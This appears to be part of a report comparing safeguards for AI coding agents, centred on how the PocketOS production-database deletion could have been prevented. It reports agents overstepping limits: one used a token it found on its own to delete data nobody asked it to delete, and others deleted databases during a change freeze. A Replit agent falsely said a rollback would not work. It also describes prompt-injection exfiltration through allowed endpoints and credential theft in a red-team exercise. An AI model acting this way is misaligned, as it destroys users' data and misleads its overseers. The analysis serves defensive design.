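A pre-action hook runs once before a tool call, while a sandbox applies its limits each time a process tries to open a file or contact a server during the command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that in Claude Code these limits also cover every script and program the command starts. In the test-data example, the sandbox therefore stopped a connection that a hook could not have detected by checking the command.

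Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent controlled by an attacker could send out any secret file it can read. It could also escape by changing files outside the sandbox if its file access were not limited.

An operating system works with files, processes and network addresses, so it can't apply rules about anything else. It can let an assistant reach a payment service, but it can't cap daily transfers, as a hook can. If a sandbox lets the assistant delete either of two files, it can't determine which one the user wanted to delete.

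An attacker can also misuse an address that the sandbox permits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that outsiders found in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. Instructions planted in a file led Claude to upload the user's other files to those servers, but into the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination, which was on the allow list. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that also checks whether a request carries the session's own credentials.

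In another case, a sandbox would have worked better than a model's judgement. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A model that checks whether the user asked for an action is little help when the instruction comes from the user. A sandbox that keeps the credentials out of reach, or blocks the address, works whether or not the user gave the instruction.

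A sandbox on the user's machine also can't limit what a tool does on another computer. Codex always asks for approval before calling an outside tool that the tool's maker has labelled as destructive, but this depends on the label being accurate. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of running a local MCP server inside the sandbox.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that combines features of both controls. Before a tool runs, the agent software passes AgentBouncer the tool's description and the model's latest reply. While the tool runs, AgentBouncer intercepts its system calls and network requests, and uses the description and reply to decide whether to allow each one. A denied request fails with a permission error. A language model makes some of these decisions, and when it denies a request, the agent receives an explanation after the tool finishes. AgentBouncer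 could allow a connection for one tool call and deny the same connection for another, which a fixed list of addresses can't do.

Isolation can also fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another in July 2026 managed to communicate.

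### The upkeep of a sandbox

Anthropic complains that sandboxes are laborious and don't suit tasks that need the network or the host machine, and this applies to Codex too. Before Auto-review, Codex often had to stop and wait for approval of a routine network request or a simple Python script.

Some users respond by turning the sandbox off, and others write exceptions that are far too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, which removes most of the protection. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox at all.

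OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox when too many ordinary actions need review. A developer can add one scratch folder, or allow a specific command such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. These exceptions have to be updated as the project changes.

In return, people have fewer decisions to make. Anthropic reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%.

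Stronger isolation also causes problems. Anthropic at first ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, so Cowork didn't work at all if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside the machine and left only code execution inside.

The virtual machine also prevented companies' security software from inspecting what the agent did inside it. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

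### What an audit log can and cannot do

An audit log can help people repair damage and improve the rules, but it can't stop the action it records. Ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed. OpenAI finds them less useful for working out why Codex did something or what the user wanted, so it also records prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network proxy's decisions.

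*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five things to record for each call: the tool's name, its full arguments, its output, the time and the policy decision. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) adds the session, the agent's plan, the credential that authorised the call and the version of the policy that allowed it. Investigators need the version because the rules may have changed since the incident. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes agent software that also keeps traces developers can replay to help find which call or decision caused a failure.

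Codex exports such a log only if someone turns the feature on, and it leaves out the text of prompts by default. OpenAI logs its own staff's prompts but recommends that other companies do so only if their policies explicitly permit it, because prompts can contain source code and personal or confidential data. Tool arguments and outputs can contain the same kinds of data, so a detailed log needs access controls and a limit on how long the company keeps it. The terminal version of Codex can't send its records to the company's log server if a sandbox blocks its network access.

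The value of a log depends on who reads it and how soon. At OpenAI, when security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about something Codex did, an AI agent examines the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any network blocks. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the activity was normal, a harmless mistake or a real problem. If they act within minutes, they may be able to revoke a stolen credential before anyone uses it, but if nobody reads the log until a quarterly review, they can only use it to work out what happened.

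Some harmful actions look normal in a log. Anthropic notes that if planted text leads an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An investigator would need to compare the call with the user's request. Planted text can also end up in the log and mislead an AI agent that reads it.

### AEGIS: a check with a log attached

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, present an open-source system that checks tool calls before they run and records every decision. It does the job of a pre-action hook for 14 agent frameworks, the software kits with which developers build agents. AEGIS handles a call in three stages:

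1. Extract. It collects all the text in the call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If the arguments are too deep or too long to read fully, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. Scan. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as altered database queries and attempts to read password files.
3. Decide. It applies the company's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. The agent stays paused while it waits, for up to five minutes.

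Yuan and colleagues introduce the system with an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and planted text leads the agent to propose a database command that would read the user table and then delete the audit log. The log would be no use after such an attack if the agent's own account could delete it.

AEGIS makes changes to its log detectable by linking the entries. Each entry has a hash, calculated from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

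hₙ = SHA-256(dₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here dₙ is the content of entry n, ‖ means joining the two pieces, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If somebody changes entry 5, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used to compute entry 6's hash. An intruder could recalculate every later hash, so AEGIS also signs each entry with a secret key, which helps only if the intruder can't get the key.

The chain can't reveal an action that AEGIS never recorded. It also can't reveal that someone deleted the most recent entries unless a copy of the latest hash exists elsewhere. A company can reduce the risk of deletion and tampering by sending each entry straight to a server that the agent can't write to.

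Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 48 of 48 |
| Harmless calls wrongly blocked | 6 of 500 (1.2%) |
| Median delay over 1,000 calls | 8.3 milliseconds |

The delay is negligible compared with the one to 30 seconds a model often takes to reply, but the test ran on a local installation, and a distant server would be slower. The 48 attacks used documented techniques in categories AEGIS was designed to detect, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch new ones. Even for similar attacks, catching all 48 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. AEGIS also can't check calls that bypass the software it is attached to, a weakness it shares with Codex's hooks.

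*Auditable Agents* cites these tests for a modest conclusion, that checking calls and keeping a tamper-evident log is practical.

### Finding a bad rule among the refusals

All six of AEGIS's false blocks came from one pattern, meant to detect "or" conditions that attackers add to database queries to make them return more than they should. Ordinary queries also use "or", for instance to find reviews with one or two stars.

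If the log records the rule behind each refusal, a team can group refusals by rule. Here, all six would fall into one group, and the team could see from a few of the queries that the pattern was too broad. Yuan and colleagues suggest an exception for the particular tool, which keeps the pattern active everywhere else.

A rule that refuses many calls can still be a good one. The airline's cancellation gate refused more calls than any other gate, and every refusal was correct. To judge a rule, someone has to check a sample of its refusals against the policy or see how often people overrule them. OpenAI similarly uses its Codex logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts and where the settings need adjusting.

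Misses appear in the log as ordinary allowed calls, so to find them a team has to sample the allowed calls too, or trace damage that someone has noticed back through the log.

### The four layers compared

| Layer | What it receives | When it acts | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-action hook | The proposed call, and any records it can look up | Before the call | Effects that the call doesn't show, and tools that don't trigger the hook | Milliseconds for simple code, plus the work of writing and testing rules |
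| Sandbox | Each attempt to use a file or network address | While the command runs | Misuse of permitted files and addresses, and actions on other computers | Little delay for a built-in sandbox and more for a virtual machine, plus regular changes to the settings |
| Model-based check | The proposed action and part of the conversation | Before the action, or when it would leave the sandbox | Harm that looks authorised, and cases where text misleads the model | An extra model call, which can take seconds |
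| Audit log | Whatever the software records | During and after the action | Unrecorded actions, and harm that looks like normal use | Storage, privacy protection and the time of those who read it |

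## What could have stopped the PocketOS database deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model until mid-April. It deleted the database with a single request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. A hook that looks for `rm -rf` would have let the request through. A token with narrower permissions could have stopped the deletion, and a delay on deletions at Railway would have made it easy to undo.

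### One request to Railway

The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. According to Crane, the deletion happened like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the service, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
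3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, to send Railway the instruction `volumeDelete` with the volume's ID.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database and its recent backups.

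The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

The agent had been given written rules, but nothing enforced them. One was never to guess. Another, which the agent quoted afterwards, banned destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a version-control program, so that rule, read literally, did not cover a request to Railway. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, however, describes the rules file as banning destructive commands in general.

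### The date and the recovered data

Crane wrote in a post on April 25 that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also dates it to April 24. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.

Reports differ more widely on how much data PocketOS lost. When Crane wrote the post, the company was running on a three-month-old backup and rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) therefore describes the three months of data as permanently lost.

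Railway recovered the data that Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both companies confirmed the recovery and that it took 30 minutes once Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* explains that the old backup was a stopgap for about two days. The delay was partly due to a support engineer who mistakenly thought somebody was already working on the case, a Railway spokesperson told Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

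The recovery was probably complete, but the explicit claim that it was comes from Railway. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". Crane reports in a follow-up post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), that Railway has recovered the data, without saying how much. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

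### What Railway and Cursor replied

Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and sent the published command, and that Railway deleted the volume at once. The details about the task, the credential problem, the token's purpose and the agent's rules come from Crane's account. ServiceNow's writer reports that Crane later showed the rules file, the token file, the session log and Railway's record of the deletion on screen. This supports Crane's account, although ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents and uses the incident to advertise it.

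The least certain part is why the agent deleted the database. When asked to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. ServiceNow warns that an agent can produce a fluent explanation unrelated to what caused its actions.

Crane blames Railway more than Cursor and complains that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that developers could already limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious when a customer created a token. Crane is still partly right, because none of these limits would restrict a token to one kind of operation, such as changing domains.

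Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering production systems. Cursor appears not to have replied publicly. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported that neither answered, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement.

### Seven controls tested against the facts

This analysis is based on the command that Crane published, not on a test of these controls. Crane did not say which Cursor settings PocketOS used.

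| Control | Would it have stopped the call? | Main assumption | Ordinary work it would hinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook that refuses named delete commands | No, unless the list included `volumeDelete` | The instruction appears in the command | Very little with narrow patterns; a ban on the word "delete" would block many code searches |
| Hook that allows only listed hosts | Yes, if Railway was not listed | The address appears in the command | Deployments through Railway and downloads from new sites |
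| Sandbox with network limits | Yes, if Railway was not listed | The command runs inside the sandbox | The same deployments and downloads, whichever program makes them |
| Model-based check | Probably | The model receives the user's request and the full command | Some permitted actions, plus a delay for each check |
| Token limited to staging | Yes | The agent can find no broader token, and Railway enforces the limit | Production tasks, which would need another token |
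| Delayed deletion at Railway | No, but PocketOS could have undone it | Somebody notices within 48 hours | Immediate, permanent erasure of data |
| Audit log | No | None | None, though someone has to store, protect and read the log |

### Checks on the agent's side

The `rm` hook from Anthropic's reference would not have blocked the command, because it contained no `rm` and deleted no local file. Adding `volumeDelete` to the hook's list would have worked, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand, and Crane did not know that the token could delete a volume. A broader search for "delete" would have had to ignore case to match `volumeDelete`.

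Advice on Cursor's forum has the same weakness. After a different deletion, a reply in *Critical incident* recommends not letting Cursor automatically run commands that delete or move files. That would not affect `curl`. A reply in *Cursor delete files* favours letting only read-only commands run automatically, which should have made Cursor ask before it ran `curl`. The outcome would then have depended on whether the person reading the prompt approved the command, and most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous one.

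Both network controls could have stopped the deletion only if Railway was not on the list of allowed hosts. PocketOS runs its service on Railway, so a developer might well have allowed it to let the agent deploy code or read logs. Railway's API receives requests to read data and requests to delete it at the same address, so a list of hosts can't allow one and refuse the other. A proxy could do that only by decrypting each request and reading the instruction inside.

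Unlike the hook, the sandbox would have blocked the connection even if the agent had put the request in a script. It could also have kept the agent from reading the token, provided someone had known which file to protect. Limits on writing to local files would not have helped, because the volume was on Railway's computers. For the same reason, Tether could not have undone the deletion by discarding its copy of the file system.

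A model-based check would have had good evidence for blocking the command. The user had asked for a task in staging, and the command explicitly included a deletion that nobody had requested. The agent was also using a credential it had happened to find, which Anthropic gives as an example of overeager behaviour.

If auto mode had missed the deletion, the most likely reason would be that the volume's ID does not show what the volume contains. A model might have classified the volume as part of staging and the deletion as part of the repair. Looking up the volume's environment before the decision would have reduced that risk. Auto mode missed some real overeager actions in Anthropic's tests, so a block was likely but not certain. PocketOS would also have needed a similar check in Cursor, because auto mode is part of Claude Code.

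### Limits on the token

If the only token the agent could find had been limited to staging, Railway would probably have refused to delete the production volume. That protection would not have depended on which program the agent used or on its assumptions about the volume. The agent could still have destroyed the staging data, which is usually much easier to replace.

Railway's published code lets one volume ID cover copies in several environments, so limiting the token to one environment would have helped only if Railway applied the limit to every copy that the request affected. The token was also needed to change web domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, as seems likely, a staging token could not have changed them. A token limited to the production environment could have, but it might also have been able to delete the production volume.

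PocketOS needed either a token that could only change domains, which Railway did not offer, or a safer place to keep its token with broader permissions. A password store that releases the token only to a person would have kept the agent from finding it in a file, but would have added a step whenever someone changed a domain.

An agent can use any credential it can read, so a developer has to count every readable token as part of the agent's permissions, even one the agent finds on its own. When critics on X suggested that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, according to Information Age, "Didn't give it access, it found it".

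Railway now steers agents toward its MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent gets a short-lived token that nobody has to store on disk. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and connecting to the server does not remove an old token from the developer's machine. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

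### A delay at Railway

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, but the agent's request did not go through it. When someone deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours before erasing it. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab, also describes restricting destructive changes to administrators, who had to pass two-factor authentication if it was set up.

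The code in that post deletes a volume immediately unless the caller requests a delay. The older API call that the agent used had no delay. After the incident, Railway added the 48-hour wait to API deletions and also delayed the removal of backups.

With that delay, PocketOS could probably have been running again the same afternoon, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Unlike a hook, the delay does not depend on recognising a dangerous command or on knowing whether a person or an agent sent it.

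Crane wants Railway to go further and require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one sent by text message. This would have stopped the call, but it would also interrupt the scripts that Abdelwahab says rely on Railway's API to act without a person present. A delay lets those scripts keep working, although a company that must erase data immediately would need an exception.

The delay covers only the deletion of a whole volume. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had replaced a volume by accident asked for help on Railway's forum. The reply said that the 48-hour period applies if the customer deleted the old volume, but not if they wiped it. The delay presumably wouldn't protect against an agent that emptied the database's tables either. A company needs a way to restore earlier data in such cases. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes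 a command that restores a database to an earlier moment as a separate service and leaves the original in place.

An audit log could not have stopped the deletion, because nobody reads a log and reacts within nine seconds. It was useful afterwards, since the session log and Railway's record of the deletion are much better evidence of what the agent did than the explanation it wrote.

### Replit and DataTalks.Club

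In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Limited credentials would have helped here too, because an agent working in development could change the production database. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. A list of allowed hosts would have been less useful if the agent needed the same database server for its ordinary work.

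The DataTalks.Club case is different because the agent was supposed to manage the infrastructure. In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data course site, described how a Claude Code agent deleted the site's production database while trying to remove duplicates the agent had created by mistake. He had let the agent run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems. According to Chandler, the new website Grigorev was building shared its infrastructure with the course platform, so a token limited to that infrastructure would still have reached the database.

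A hook on named commands would have helped Grigorev more than it would have helped PocketOS, because it could have required his approval for every Terraform command that changes or destroys infrastructure. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev then turned on deletion protection, which prevents a database from being deleted until someone switches the protection off, and began checking daily that the backups could be restored.
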